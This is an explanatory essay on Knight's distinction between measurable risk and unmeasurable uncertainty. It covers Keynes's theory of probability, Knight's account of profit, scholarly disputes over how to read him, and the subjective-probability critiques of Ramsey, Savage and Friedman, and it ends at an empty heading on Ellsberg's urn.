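# Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty

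## What Knight and Keynes meant by probability that cannot be measured

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Under risk, a person does not know which outcome will occur but knows the chance of each, as with a throw of a fair die. Under uncertainty, nobody can measure the chances, as when a company is deciding whether to launch a product unlike anything on the market. Later writers coined the label "Knightian uncertainty" for situations where no single probability is justified, though not all of them use it in Knight's sense.

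A probability is a number between 0 (the thing cannot happen) and 1 (it must). An expected value is the sum of all possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $60 if a fair die lands on six, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $60 × 1/6, or $10. No single throw pays $10, but someone who plays thousands of times will average close to $10 a throw and can plan on it. Without the 1/6, that person could not calculate the expected value. Knight's argument is largely about where such probabilities come from, and what people do when they have no way to get them.

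Knight (1885–1972) grew up on an Illinois farm and studied natural science and German before taking his doctorate at Cornell, according to Econlib's *Knight's Life*. Alvin Johnson, one of his teachers there, suggested profit as a thesis topic in 1914. Cornell accepted the thesis, "A Theory of Business Profit", in 1916, as Emmett (2020) recounts in *The Writing and Reception of Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*. It won second prize in an essay competition in 1917, and Knight then rewrote it completely for publication in 1921. He spent most of his later career at the University of Chicago, where his students included Milton Friedman and George Stigler.

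Knight wanted to explain why profit exists. In the economist's model of perfect competition, rival firms compete until a product sells for exactly what it cost to make, including wages and interest, leaving no profit. Yet real firms make profits and losses all the time. Some economists had answered that profit is the reward for taking risks. Knight replied that they were using "risk" to mean both measurable and unmeasurable chances of loss. A business can treat a measurable chance of loss as a cost, much like an insurance premium, so only the unmeasurable kind leaves room for profit.

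### A die, a burning building and a factory

Perfect competition presupposes that everyone knows practically everything relevant. In his seventh chapter, Knight examined what people actually know, starting with how they make predictions. We predict how a thing will behave by classing it with other things whose behaviour we have seen. Sometimes the whole class behaves alike, but more often only a proportion does. Knight pointed out that a known proportion can guide action about as well as a universal rule. Someone can plan accordingly whether they know that ninety per cent of X are Y or that forty per cent are. He then distinguished three kinds of judgment about such proportions.

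Knight called the first kind *a priori* probability, and his example is a perfect die. Anyone can work out from the shape of the die that each face has one chance in six. He wrote that it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to check, and if someone did, nobody would let the result overturn the calculation. Businesses almost never face probabilities of this kind.

Statistical probability is the kind that businesses do encounter. An insurer cannot deduce from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn down next year, so it has to count past fires. The resulting figure describes the group of buildings. No one would confidently say that a particular building has a definite real chance of burning on a particular day, whereas we feel that the chance of rolling a six with a die is "really" one in six on a particular throw.

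The remaining kind of probability is the estimate, where there is "no valid basis of any kind" for classing the case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering a large outlay to expand his works. The manufacturer does what arithmetic he can, but he ends up with a judgment about how things will turn out. Knight asked how probable it is that this judgment is wrong by any given amount. The manufacturer cannot calculate that probability as he could for a die, and he cannot work it out from past cases because too few resemble his in plant, market and moment. Knight thought that most decisions, in business and elsewhere, are of this kind.

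### Why everything depends on the grouping

The three therefore differ in how good a class the case belongs to. A proportion found in a group is informative about a member only to the extent that the members resemble each other in the respects that matter. In an example Knight took from the statistics textbooks of his day, American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This does not show that the Philippines were a healthy place to live, because the general population includes infants and the very old, while the soldiers included neither. Actuaries deal with this problem by dividing their groups into smaller, more uniform ones, and by adjusting the figure for a building that looks safer or more dangerous than its group.

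Knight found that this demand for likeness leads to a paradox when taken to its limit. If a group of men and their circumstances were identical in every respect, the men would presumably all die at the same moment, which seems to leave no proportion to measure. He resolved this by arguing that chance is real. In an ideal class, the members differ only in factors that nothing determines, and successive throws of a die come close to that. He rejected the common view that probability merely expresses ignorance. He argued that when we call a coin fair, we know that there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely being unaware of one. Otherwise, long runs of tosses would not come out as the calculation predicts. He admitted that he could not prove this, because no one can show that the spins of the wheels at Monte Carlo were not already determined in the primeval nebula.

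Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, draws on earlier work by the Cambridge economist Jochen Runde to point out a gap in Knight's definition of *a priori* probability. Throws of a loaded die are as alike as throws of a fair one, but nobody can calculate the loaded die's chances without knowing how it is weighted, so someone has to throw it and count. The definition therefore has to require equally probable outcomes as well as similar cases. This condition is easy to add, since Knight himself says a few pages earlier that the mathematics of chance always starts from equally probable alternatives.

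Knight called the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities "a matter of degree only", because no insurer ever has a perfectly uniform group and almost every decision bears some resemblance to others. Yet in summing up the chapter he says that the fallibility of an opinion must be "radically distinguished" from probability of either measurable type. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, follows the second remark and treats the distinction as binary, while Rizzo and Dold (2021), in *Knightian uncertainty*, follow the first and find a continuum in which many real problems mix risk with uncertainty. The text favours Rizzo and Dold on how cases differ from one another. Knight draws the sharp line when he turns to the consequences for business, which depend on whether a firm can pool its case with enough others to make the losses predictable.

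### An estimate of an estimate

Knight wrote that people can assign probabilities under uncertainty, and that the point could hardly be overemphasised. This is nearly the opposite of a common summary of his view, that they cannot. A manufacturer considering an expansion forms the best estimate he can of how it will turn out, and is then likely to estimate the chance that he is right. His decision depends on both estimates. Two factory owners may expect the same return from the same new wing, but one builds while the other waits, because only one of them trusts his own figure. Knight was disagreeing with the economist Irving Fisher, who held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself.

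A manufacturer who estimates the results of an expansion can also express his confidence in that estimate as a fraction, for example by saying he is three-quarters sure. Knight objected to treating this fraction as a measured probability. An insurer's claim that three buildings in a thousand will burn can be checked against a year's fires in a large enough group. The manufacturer's figure cannot be checked this way, because there is no group of sufficiently similar expansions in which to count how often such judgments came true. Knight wrote that speaking of an objective probability that the judgment is correct is "meaningless and fatally misleading". He still used the word "probability" for estimates, but only because he saw no hope of changing how people talk.

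Knight conceded that anyone can form a class by relaxing the standard of similarity, and could ask, for example, what share of all factory extensions succeed. But he doubted that a sensible manufacturer would trust the answer over his own view of his case. A more serious possibility is to group one person's judgments, made in all sorts of situations, and see how often that person is right. Knight thought that people do this constantly, if only roughly. He called the ability to judge well the main thing that makes a man useful in business, and firms choose and pay people based on how well they think those people judge. He also conceded that the only way to determine the value of an estimate is to tabulate instances, and that doing so turns the estimate into a statistical probability.

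The boundary between risk and uncertainty can therefore shift, because it depends on which records exist and how closely the recorded cases match the new one. Someone who kept a careful record of a manager's predictions and their outcomes in one narrow field could bring some of those predictions closer to measurable risk. Knight claims that for most important business decisions no such record exists or could be good enough. This is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong in a given trade.

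### Keynes: probability as a relation to evidence

In the same year, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published a book that approached similar questions from an entirely different starting point. *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) began as a fellowship dissertation at Cambridge, and Keynes wrote it for philosophers. Economists largely ignored it at first, according to Runde's *Probability, risk and uncertainty* (2021). Knight and Keynes reached their views independently, according to Dimand's *Keynes, Knight, and Fundamental Uncertainty* (2021).

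Keynes treated probability as a branch of logic. In a proof the premises make the conclusion certain, but in most reasoning they only support it, and a probability is the degree of that support. He wrote *a/h* for the probability of a conclusion *a* on evidence *h*, and insisted that *a* on its own has no probability, just as no town is "three miles away" without a starting point. New evidence changes the probability, but the old one was not a mistake. Logic fixes how much belief the evidence justifies, whatever anyone's opinion. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey later attacked this last idea, and Keynes partly conceded.

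Keynes argued that many of these relations have no numerical value, even though underwriters at Lloyd's of London will quote a price on practically anything. His example was their prices for the American presidential election of 1912. In August the market charged 60 per cent of the sum insured for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won, 30 per cent for Taft and 20 per cent for Roosevelt. A broker who sold £100 of cover on each man took in £110 and would have to pay out £100 whichever of the three won, so he was guaranteed a profit without having to measure anybody's chances.

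Keynes took another example from a court case about a newspaper beauty contest. Readers' votes produced 50 finalists, from whom one man was to choose 12 winners. One finalist lost her chance to appear before him and sued. A judge on appeal reasoned that 12 prizes among 50 women gave an average chance of about one in four. Keynes thought this rough justice, because the court reached its number by ignoring part of the evidence. The plaintiff had come top of her district, which improved her chances by some amount that nobody could state, and the result depended on one man's taste. A manufacturer who estimates his chances from the success rate of all factory extensions likewise ignores evidence about his own.

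Keynes held that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. When someone sets out for a walk and the barometer is high but the clouds are black, sometimes rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. He thought the sensible course was then to take the umbrella or leave it on a whim, without wasting time on the debate. He explained this by comparing probability to similarity. A book bound in blue morocco leather and a book in red calfskin are both more like a book in red morocco than a book in blue calfskin is. But there may be no answer to which of the two is closer to the red morocco, since one matches it in leather and the other in colour. Probabilities likewise lie along many different paths between impossibility and certainty, and one is greater than another only if both lie on the same path. Probabilities have numerical values on only one of these paths,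 where reasoning can divide a problem into equally probable alternatives.

Keynes allowed that many probabilities that cannot be measured still fall between numerical limits. Zappia argues in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years* that one can therefore treat a person who holds them as having a range of probabilities rather than a single figure.

### Two urns and the weight of evidence

Keynes added a second measure, which he called the weight of an argument. Weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence, whereas probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. A new relevant fact may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

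Keynes gives the example of two urns. We know that the first contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The second contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but the weight behind that answer is greater for the first.

Suppose that the half-and-half urn and the unknown urn each hold 100 balls, and that we treat every mixture in the unknown urn, from no white balls to 100, as equally likely. Averaging over those mixtures, the probability of drawing white from the unknown urn is also 1/2. If we draw a white ball from each urn and put it back, the probability of white on the next draw is still 1/2 for the half-and-half urn, because we already knew its contents. For the unknown urn it rises to 0.67, because mixtures with many white balls have become more likely. Keynes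 made the general point that the more we know about something, the less each further observation tends to change our opinion.

He warned against turning this into a definition, though. Suppose a quantity might be any whole number from 5 to 9, and new evidence rules out 6 and 7. The weight has increased because we know more, but the remaining possibilities may be more spread out than before. He also rejected the idea that extra evidence makes it more probable that the probability "really is" 1/2. A probability describes what a given body of evidence supports, and 1/2 is exactly right for each urn on the evidence we have about it.

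Knight distinguishes a manufacturer's estimate from his trust in it, and Keynes distinguishes probability from weight. Runde calls the two distinctions similar. He is right that each man saw a second quantity beside the probability and connected it with action, but the quantities differ. Gerrard thinks the difference is so fundamental that it rules out any useful merger of the two theories, because Knight's second estimate is the chance of being correct, and Keynes expressly denied that weight is such a chance. A manager may have read every report on a market and still know from experience that he judges such markets badly, so his evidence has high weight but his confidence, in Knight's sense, is low. Knight thought confidence was of the greatest practical importance, while Keynes was unsure whether weight mattered much in practice and could find no principle for deciding when to stop gathering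 evidence and act.

### Where they part

Both men used urns as examples, and Knight's shows their deeper disagreement. An urn holds three red balls for every black one. One man knows this, and another knows only that both colours are present. If the second man has to bet, Knight says, he must treat the chances as even. Knight was willing to attribute that judgment to ignorance. But a long series of draws will bear out the three-to-one ratio known to the first man, and Knight did not see how ignorance could produce that result. He thought the ratio must reflect something truly undetermined in the drawing of the ball. In Keynes's theory, each man has the probability that fits his evidence, and neither is closer to a "real" one. If the second man learns the proportions, he acquires a new probability rather than uncovering a hidden one.

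Gerrard observes that Keynes's scheme can accommodate Knight's. One can restate a claim about dice or fires as a proposition about a series of repeatable events, supported by evidence, without changing the theory of profit. That seems right for the economics, but the two accounts still have different implications for how to use evidence. Knight thought that differences between the cases in a class weaken any figure drawn from it. Keynes thought that variety could help, because a generalisation that has held under many different conditions deserves more trust than one tested repeatedly under the same conditions. A person facing an unusual decision will therefore find few usable precedents on Knight's view, but may find plenty of relevant evidence on Keynes's, even though it does not yield a number.

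The *Cambridge Journal of Economics* marked the centenary of both books with a special issue, in which some contributors stress the differences between them. Packard, Bylund and Clark (2021), in *Keynes and Knight on uncertainty*, trace the two theories to radically different philosophical assumptions and see much more difference between them than earlier scholars had. O'Donnell (2021), in *Keynes and Knight*, examines who drew the distinction first, whether each version is logically coherent and whether either man changed his mind. He departs from the conventional view.

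Keynes returned to the subject as an economist in his *General Theory* of 1936, where a footnote explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight. The following year, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and neither is the chance that a lottery will pick a particular government bond for repayment. Life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of what he meant by uncertain were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, when a new invention will become obsolete, and the position of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases. "We simply do not know," he wrote, and added that people who have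 to act anyway behave as if they had done the calculation.

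## How unmeasurable uncertainty produces profit

Profit in Knight's sense is usually smaller than the figure in a company's accounts. Suppose a baker takes in $300,000 a year and spends $240,000 on flour, rent and staff. Her accountant reports a profit of $60,000. If she could earn $45,000 managing another bakery and $15,000 by investing the money tied up in her ovens elsewhere, Knight would count the whole $60,000 as wages and interest, and her profit as zero.

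Under perfect competition, every business ends up earning just enough to cover its costs. If bread sold for more than it cost to make, more people would open bakeries, bidding up bakers' wages and undercutting each other's prices until the gap closed. If it sold for less, some bakeries would close until the price recovered. Knight thought this tendency was real, and wanted to know why it never fully eliminates profits and losses. Two American economists, J. B. Clark and F. B. Hawley, had recently given rival answers.

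### Why change and known risks leave no profit

Clark attributed profit to change: population and capital grow, methods improve, efficient firms replace inefficient ones, and consumers want new things. The first firm to use an invention produces more cheaply and keeps the difference between its costs and the market price. Then its rivals copy the invention, and the gain passes to workers and customers. Because inventions keep coming, some firm is always making a profit.

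Knight argued that change produces profit only when it is unforeseen. If everyone knows that a railway will reach a town in five years, buyers of land there pay for the advantage now, and the railway's arrival brings them no more than an ordinary return. Similarly, if the results of inventing were predictable, people would take it up until it paid no better than other work, and inventors would earn only wages. Profit can also appear without progress, when conditions fluctuate unpredictably or when a change that everyone expected fails to happen. Knight concluded that profit comes from the difference between what happens and what people expected when they made their plans.

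Hawley attributed profit to risk. He argued that risk is unpleasant and people accept it only if they are paid more than the average loss, so risk-takers as a group must make a profit. Knight replied that Hawley had assumed the average loss is known. When it is known, a business can get rid of the risk for a small fee, so it has no reason to demand a large reward for bearing it.

Knight took an example from the German economist Hans von Mangoldt, in which some champagne bottles burst before the producer can sell them. Knight gave no figures, but suppose a producer fills 1,000 bottles at $9.50 each, or $9,500 in all, and 5 per cent of them burst. The remaining 950 bottles have cost $10 each, and competition brings the price to $10. Customers pay for the breakage as they do for any other production cost. If 20 per cent burst, each remaining bottle would cost about $11.88, and champagne would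 be more expensive but no more profitable.

The number of bottles that burst will vary from year to year around an average of 50. If each of the 1,000 bottles has a 5 per cent chance of bursting, independently of the others, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from their average) is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7 bottles. In roughly 95 years out of 100, between 36 and 64 bottles will burst, and each intact bottle will cost between $9.85 and $10.15. A producer who makes only 20 bottles a year expects to lose one, but will lose three or more about one year in thirteen.

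Small producers can get the same steadiness by sharing their losses. Knight called this pooling consolidation, and its familiar form is insurance. Suppose a warehouse worth $300,000 has a three in a thousand chance of burning down in a year. Its owner will lose either nothing or the full $300,000. An insurer with 100,000 such warehouses expects 300 fires and will usually have between 265 and 335. Each owner can therefore avoid this risk by paying about $900 a year plus a share of the insurer's running costs. If insurers know the chances and compete with one another, they make no profit either.

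In practice, fire insurance does not remove all uncertainty. Fires spread, so losses cluster, and the policies Knight described did not cover the business a factory loses while it is shut. He thought the part of the loss nobody could calculate left room for both the insurer and the owner to make a profit or a loss.

### Buying now and selling later

Production takes time, so a firm that starts work today does not know exactly what its labour and materials will yield, or what customers will want when the goods are ready. Knight observed that customers seldom order in advance, because they do not know what they will want. A clothing firm can predict how many people in a city will buy a winter coat more easily than most of those people can predict whether they will buy one. Producers therefore do the forecasting and make goods for a general market. Most of them then leave the forecasting to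 a smaller group, the entrepreneurs, who hire labour, land and capital at agreed rates and decide how to use them.

Employers bid for workers according to what they think the work will bring in, and their bidding sets a market wage that reflects what they expect as a group. An employer who is certain that a worker is worth twice that wage still pays only the market wage. Knight wrote that, in a sense, nothing determines the entrepreneur's own income. It is whatever remains after everyone else has received the agreed amount.

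Suppose coat makers generally expect a wool coat to sell for $100 next winter. They bid for cloth and tailors until a coat costs $100 to make, counting the owner's own time and capital at market rates. One maker thinks the others are too pessimistic and commits to making 10,000 coats, at a cost of $1,000,000. The winter turns out cold, coats sell for $112, and she takes in $1,120,000. Her tailors and suppliers have already agreed to their prices, so she keeps the remaining $120,000 as profit.

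The following year everyone expects coats to sell for $112, and the bidding raises costs to match. She makes another 10,000 coats at a cost of $1,120,000. The winter is mild, and the coats sell for $104. That price would have given her a profit a year earlier, but now she loses $80,000. Her tailors again receive what she promised them.

She profited in the first year because her rivals did not foresee the price of $112. If they had, they would have bid costs up to that level and left her no profit. Knight therefore described profit as "a margin of error in calculation" by people who could have made the successful entrepreneur pay more.

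Her gain may have come from lucky weather rather than good judgment of the coat market. Knight compared business to golf, where a poor player sometimes sinks a twenty-foot putt and a good one sometimes misses from three feet. Skill can be told from luck only over many attempts, and in business the attempts are few and rarely alike.

### Responsibility, control and confidence

The tailors could have worked for a share of the sales instead of a wage. Knight attributed the wage system to differences between people. Those who trust their own judgment and are ready to act on it guarantee an income to those who are more doubtful, and in return take whatever the business earns. Hardly anyone would guarantee the results of another person's work without the power to direct it, and workers would not accept that direction without the guarantee. The same people therefore tend to have both responsibility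 and control.

Clark had argued that only an owner of capital can bear a loss, because the entrepreneur as such is "empty-handed". Knight answered that people can also pledge their future earnings. An entrepreneur without money may find a backer to guarantee the wages, which begins to separate running the business from guaranteeing its wages. Knight thought this separation was rarely complete, since a hired manager usually owns part of the business or will lose the job if it does badly. Workers who trust a manager may also accept a weaker guarantee, and to that extent they share the uncertainty.

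Ability and luck help decide which entrepreneurs make money, but their earnings as a group depend more on their self-confidence, because confident entrepreneurs bid more for labour and materials. If all coat makers overrate themselves and bid costs up to $110 a coat, and coats then sell for $100, they lose $10 on every coat and have to cover the loss from what they earn as managers or owners of capital. Knight expected such losses wherever people have plenty of "courage" but little ability. If people judge their own abilities well, profits will generally be low, whether those abilities are great or small. Profits are largest where a few people are very able and most others are too timid to compete with them. Hawley was therefore wrong to think that risk-takers as a group must gain.

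Profit depends partly on the limits of entrepreneurs' ability. If one person could run a firm of any size equally well, a few able people competing for all the workers would soon bid wages up until no profit was left. In practice, an entrepreneur's control weakens as the firm grows, so the most able entrepreneurs cannot employ everyone and do not have to pay workers as much as they could afford.

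### Why nobody insures business judgment

No two coat makers' decisions are alike, but Knight denied that this alone would prevent an insurer from pooling the decisions of thousands of them and turning their losses into a fixed cost, like burst bottles. Underwriters at Lloyd's insured businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, and against bad weather in places that had no weather records. They had to guess at the premiums. When their guesses were cautious and competent, the premiums covered the losses, because mistakes on unrelated contracts tended to cancel out. The underwriters' judgments could therefore be grouped even though the events they insured had almost nothing in common.

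Knight thought that business decisions also average out to some extent, but that people can see this only afterwards, and that a working life is too short to provide much of a record for prediction. Moral hazard, the tendency of a person protected against a loss to take less care to avoid it, also makes these decisions hard to insure. Suppose the coat maker can choose between a cautious plan that will gain $20,000 and a wild one with equal chances of gaining $200,000 or losing $300,000. The wild plan loses $50,000 on average, but if an insurer covers all her losses, it gains her $100,000 on average, which gives her a strong reason to choose it over the cautious plan. A hotel owner who insures against the postponement of a coronation cannot postpone it himself, but the coat maker controls the decision she is insuring, and the insurer cannot observe how carefully she made it.

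These difficulties shrink when one owner makes many decisions and bears all the results, since good and bad guesses then offset each other within the firm. Knight thought this was an important reason businesses had grown so large. He pointed out that even lawyers and doctors form partnerships, though the partners may all do the same work and do it alone. Corporations pool even more decisions, and their shareholders can spread their money across many companies. But moral hazard returns inside the corporation, where some members can enrich themselves at the expense of others.

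### Disputed readings

Economists disagree about what makes a situation uncertain in Knight's sense. On an older reading, which Friedman adopted when he rejected Knight's distinction, people cannot assign probabilities under uncertainty. LeRoy and Singell (1987) pointed out that Knight says people do assign them. Langlois and Cosgel (1993) write in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* that LeRoy and Singell took uncertainty to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. Causes of collapse include moral hazard and adverse selection, where the people most likely to suffer a loss are the most eager to buy insurance against it.

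Knight wrote that the kind of decision coat makers face carries a "peculiarly obstinate" moral hazard, and that uniqueness alone does not limit insurance. Both remarks seem to support LeRoy and Singell. But Knight did not equate uncertainty with uninsurability. Lloyd's could insure a coronation without any measured probability. In his second chapter, Knight considered the opposite case, a measurable risk that a "moral factor" keeps out of ordinary insurance. He expected businesses to find some other way of pooling it, so it would still produce no profit. In the eighth chapter, he described the typical business risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)". LeRoy and Singell thus defined uncertainty by uninsurability, which Knight treated as a consequence of it.

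Barzel (1987) applied a similar idea to the question of why firms exist. He found two theories in Knight's book. In one, the confident insure the timid by paying them wages. Kihlstrom and Laffont (1979) had developed this idea into a formal model in which the people least averse to risk become employers. In the other, firms exist because moral hazard makes markets fail. Barzel thought the second theory was better developed and was puzzled that Knight returned to the first. Langlois and Cosgel reply that Knight never held the first in its usual form, because his entrepreneurs are selected for judgment and managerial skill rather than for tolerance of risk. Their reply is incomplete, because Knight listed confidence and readiness to venture alongside skill. The two theories are also more compatible than Barzel supposed, because a decision-maker who guarantees everyone else's pay bears the cost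 of careless decisions, which reduces the moral hazard.

Langlois and Cosgel argue that uncertainty arises before anyone assigns a probability, because people cannot list everything that might happen. An insurer and a homeowner both know that a house will either burn down or not. The seller of a used car may know more about its faults than the buyer, but they agree on what a faulty car is. When something is truly new, people may have no shared categories on which to base a contract. Langlois and Cosgel cite Knight's remark that profit would vanish if "all the alternative possibilities are known" along with their probabilities, and his definition of an estimate as a judgment with no valid basis for "classifying instances".

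Under Knight's definition, a person can face uncertainty even when they can imagine every possible outcome. He defined risk by "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances", where an instance is a whole case, such as one factory extension, rather than an outcome. The coronation had only two relevant outcomes, on schedule or not, yet nobody could measure their chances. Unimagined outcomes are still one source of uncertainty in his theory, since he mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

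Brooke (2010) instead finds two concepts of uncertainty in the book, and a different theory of profit in Knight's work of 1942. The ninth chapter of the 1921 book allows more than one emphasis, because Knight wrote there that true profit depends on nobody being able to measure the value of a person's judgment, or on there being no organisation that could pool enough judgments to make the results predictable. Langlois and Cosgel stress the difficulty of judging, while LeRoy and Singell stress the difficulty of pooling.

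### Do entrepreneurs tolerate uncertainty better?

*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) found no significant difference between chief executives and other people in one task measuring dislike of unknown chances, although entrepreneurs might be expected to mind uncertainty less if they bear it for everyone else. The study compared 700 chief executives in China's Yangzi delta, most of whom had founded their firms, with 200 other residents of the region. In the task, participants made ten choices between a sure sum, which fell from 360 to 90 yuan over the ten choices, and a lottery that paid either 580 or 15 yuan with unknown chances. People who disliked unknown chances would switch to the lottery later. The executives switched at choice 6.25 on average and the others at 6.11. The groups did not differ reliably in their attitude to known chances either.

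The executives were more willing than the other group to compete against several rivals in a quiz and to let a stranger decide how much they received. Their taste for competition did not come from greater confidence, since they expected 48.1 per cent of participants to beat them in that quiz and the other group expected 48.9 per cent.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 910 Dutch entrepreneurs with 397 managers and 981 employees. Participants chose ten times between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. A red ball paid €300 from the known urn and between €250 and €475 from the unknown one. Entrepreneurs chose the known urn 5.88 times on average, managers 5.90 and employees 5.54. The differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, experience and income.

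Entrepreneurs minded losses less than managers and employees did. Offered ten bets, each with an even chance of winning €6 or losing between €1 and €10, they refused 4.77 on average, compared with 5.08 for managers and 5.29 for employees. They also rated themselves as the most willing to take risks. Koudstaal and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of their attitude to risk partly reflect how they feel about losing.

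These results count against Kihlstrom and Laffont's model more than against Knight. As Holm and colleagues point out, Knight did not claim that entrepreneurs are less averse to uncertainty than other people. He distinguished a person's confidence in a judgment from the willingness to take chances at a given level of confidence. Urns and lotteries test only that willingness, because nobody can judge an urn of unknown contents better than anyone else. The quiz measured the executives' confidence about trivia, not about a market they knew. The Chinese sample also left out firms less than three years old, so many of the most overconfident founders may have failed before they could be included. A closer test of Knight's theory would record entrepreneurs' forecasts for their own businesses and how much they trusted those forecasts, then check whether profits were lower in trades where entrepreneurs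 trusted their forecasts too much.

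## Whether every belief can be given a number, and how to choose if not

A manufacturer may say he is three-quarters sure of his factory extension, but Knight did not count this as a measurement, because there is no group of similar extensions to check it against. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) described a way to measure such a belief without a group of cases, by asking what the person would do because of it.

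### Reading a probability off a person's choices

A traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road, and sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose reaching the right town is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and the longest walk he would accept is as bad for him as losing 3 units. The walk gains him 10 units if he had the wrong road and nothing otherwise, so he is treating the chance of being wrong as 3/10, and his degree of belief that he has the right road is 0.7.

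The older way to measure a person's belief is to offer him a bet. If he will pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the extension succeeds, his degree of belief in its success is 0.7. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy or dislike gambling itself, and the offer may change what a person thinks. He therefore replaced dollars with a scale of value built from the person's own preferences.

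The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at the same idea. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he defined a probability as the ratio of what a person would stake on an event to the prize for being right. Economists call a number obtained this way a subjective probability. De Finetti opened his main treatise with the claim that "probability does not exist", meaning that it exists only in people's minds.

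Both men argued that a person's subjective probabilities must obey the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose the manufacturer will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the extension succeeds, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it fails. A stranger sells him both for $120. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he gets $100 back and loses $20 whether or not the extension succeeds. If he instead values each ticket at $40 and will sell at that price, the stranger buys both for $80 and collects $100. The manufacturer avoids a certain loss only if his two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1.

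A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss is now called a Dutch book. Keynes's insurance broker made one against his customers as a group when he sold cover on all three presidential candidates.

A person can avoid Dutch books and still be badly wrong. Ramsey compared the laws of probability to logic, which shows what follows from a person's assumptions but does not supply them. He allowed a person to start with any expectation about the colour of a ball in an urn, as long as their other expectations were consistent with it.

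In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician L. J. Savage listed seven postulates about preferences between actions. He proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if he assigned a single probability to every event and maximised expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but uses how much the person values each outcome instead of its amount in dollars.

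Two of these postulates matter most here, and *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) sets out both. The first requires a person's ranking of actions to be complete and consistent. Given any two actions, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires a person choosing between two actions to ignore events in which both lead to the same result. If two coat designs would earn the same in a cold winter, a coat maker choosing between them should consider only what each would earn in a mild one.

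A simple test shows how such a ranking produces a number. The manufacturer chooses between two bets, one that pays $100 if his extension succeeds and one that pays $100 if he draws a winning ticket from a box of 100. If the box contains one winning ticket, he will bet on the extension, and if it contains 99, he will bet on the draw. Someone who can always rank the two bets must switch somewhere in between. If he switches at 55 winning tickets, the probability he assigns to success is 0.55.

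### Friedman and Arrow on Knight

Savage could apparently measure the uncertainty that Knight had called unmeasurable. Milton Friedman drew that conclusion in his 1962 textbook, writing that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid and that economists could treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event (quoted by Bhidé in *Frank Knight*). Arrow (1951) had been milder in *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*. He thought Knight's uncertainties had "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities" and that people reacted to them much as they react to risks, so he could not see how much Knight gained by separating the two.

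Friedman's objection misses most of Knight's theory, because Knight agreed that people put numbers on their estimates. Bhidé thinks Friedman's reading fits the spirit of the book, since people who cannot calculate a chance often describe it in words. But Knight's explanation of profit does not depend on whether they use words or numbers. A subjective probability of 0.55 shows how one manufacturer will choose. To turn losses into a fixed cost, an insurer needs to know how many of 1,000 such extensions will succeed, and the manufacturer's estimate does not provide that. Three rivals who put the chance at 0.2, 0.55 and 0.8 can each be internally consistent, and if the boldest is right, the caution of the other two leaves him a profit.

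De Finetti rejected a sharp line between risk and uncertainty, but according to *De Finetti on Uncertainty* he accepted that the difference matters when people sensibly disagree about a probability.

Knight and Savage disagree about confidence, which Knight treated as a separate influence on a decision. Suppose the manufacturer puts the extension's chance of success at 0.6 if he has understood the market and 0.2 if he has not, and is three-quarters sure that he has. On Savage's theory, he should combine these into a single probability, 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and bet on the extension as he would on a fair coin. The 0.5 already includes his doubts, so they should not affect his decision a second time.

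### Declining to bet

The economist John Kay, who wrote *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) with Mervyn King, objects to measuring beliefs by bets. He says sensible people decline most bets because whoever offers one probably knows more than they do. He quotes a Damon Runyon story in which an old man warns his son that if he accepts a stranger's bet that the jack of spades will jump out of a brand-new deck and squirt cider in his ear, he will get an earful of cider. Kay and King had written that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay sees no sense in asking for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

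A person can avoid a Dutch book by being willing to decline bets. Suppose the manufacturer will pay at most $40 for the ticket on success and will not sell it for less than $70, while his limits for the ticket on failure are $30 and $60. A stranger who sells him both tickets receives at most $70 and has to pay out $100. A stranger who buys both pays at least $130 and collects $100. Nobody can force a loss on this manufacturer, even though he assigns no single probability to success.

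Ramsey had anticipated this reply in part. He wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. The manufacturer can refuse a stranger's tickets, but he has to either build the extension or not. On Kay's reply, he therefore doesn't need a single number, but he still needs a way to decide. Kay advises looking for plans that will hold up against events nobody predicted, and accepting that they will probably not be the best possible.

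### Ellsberg's urn

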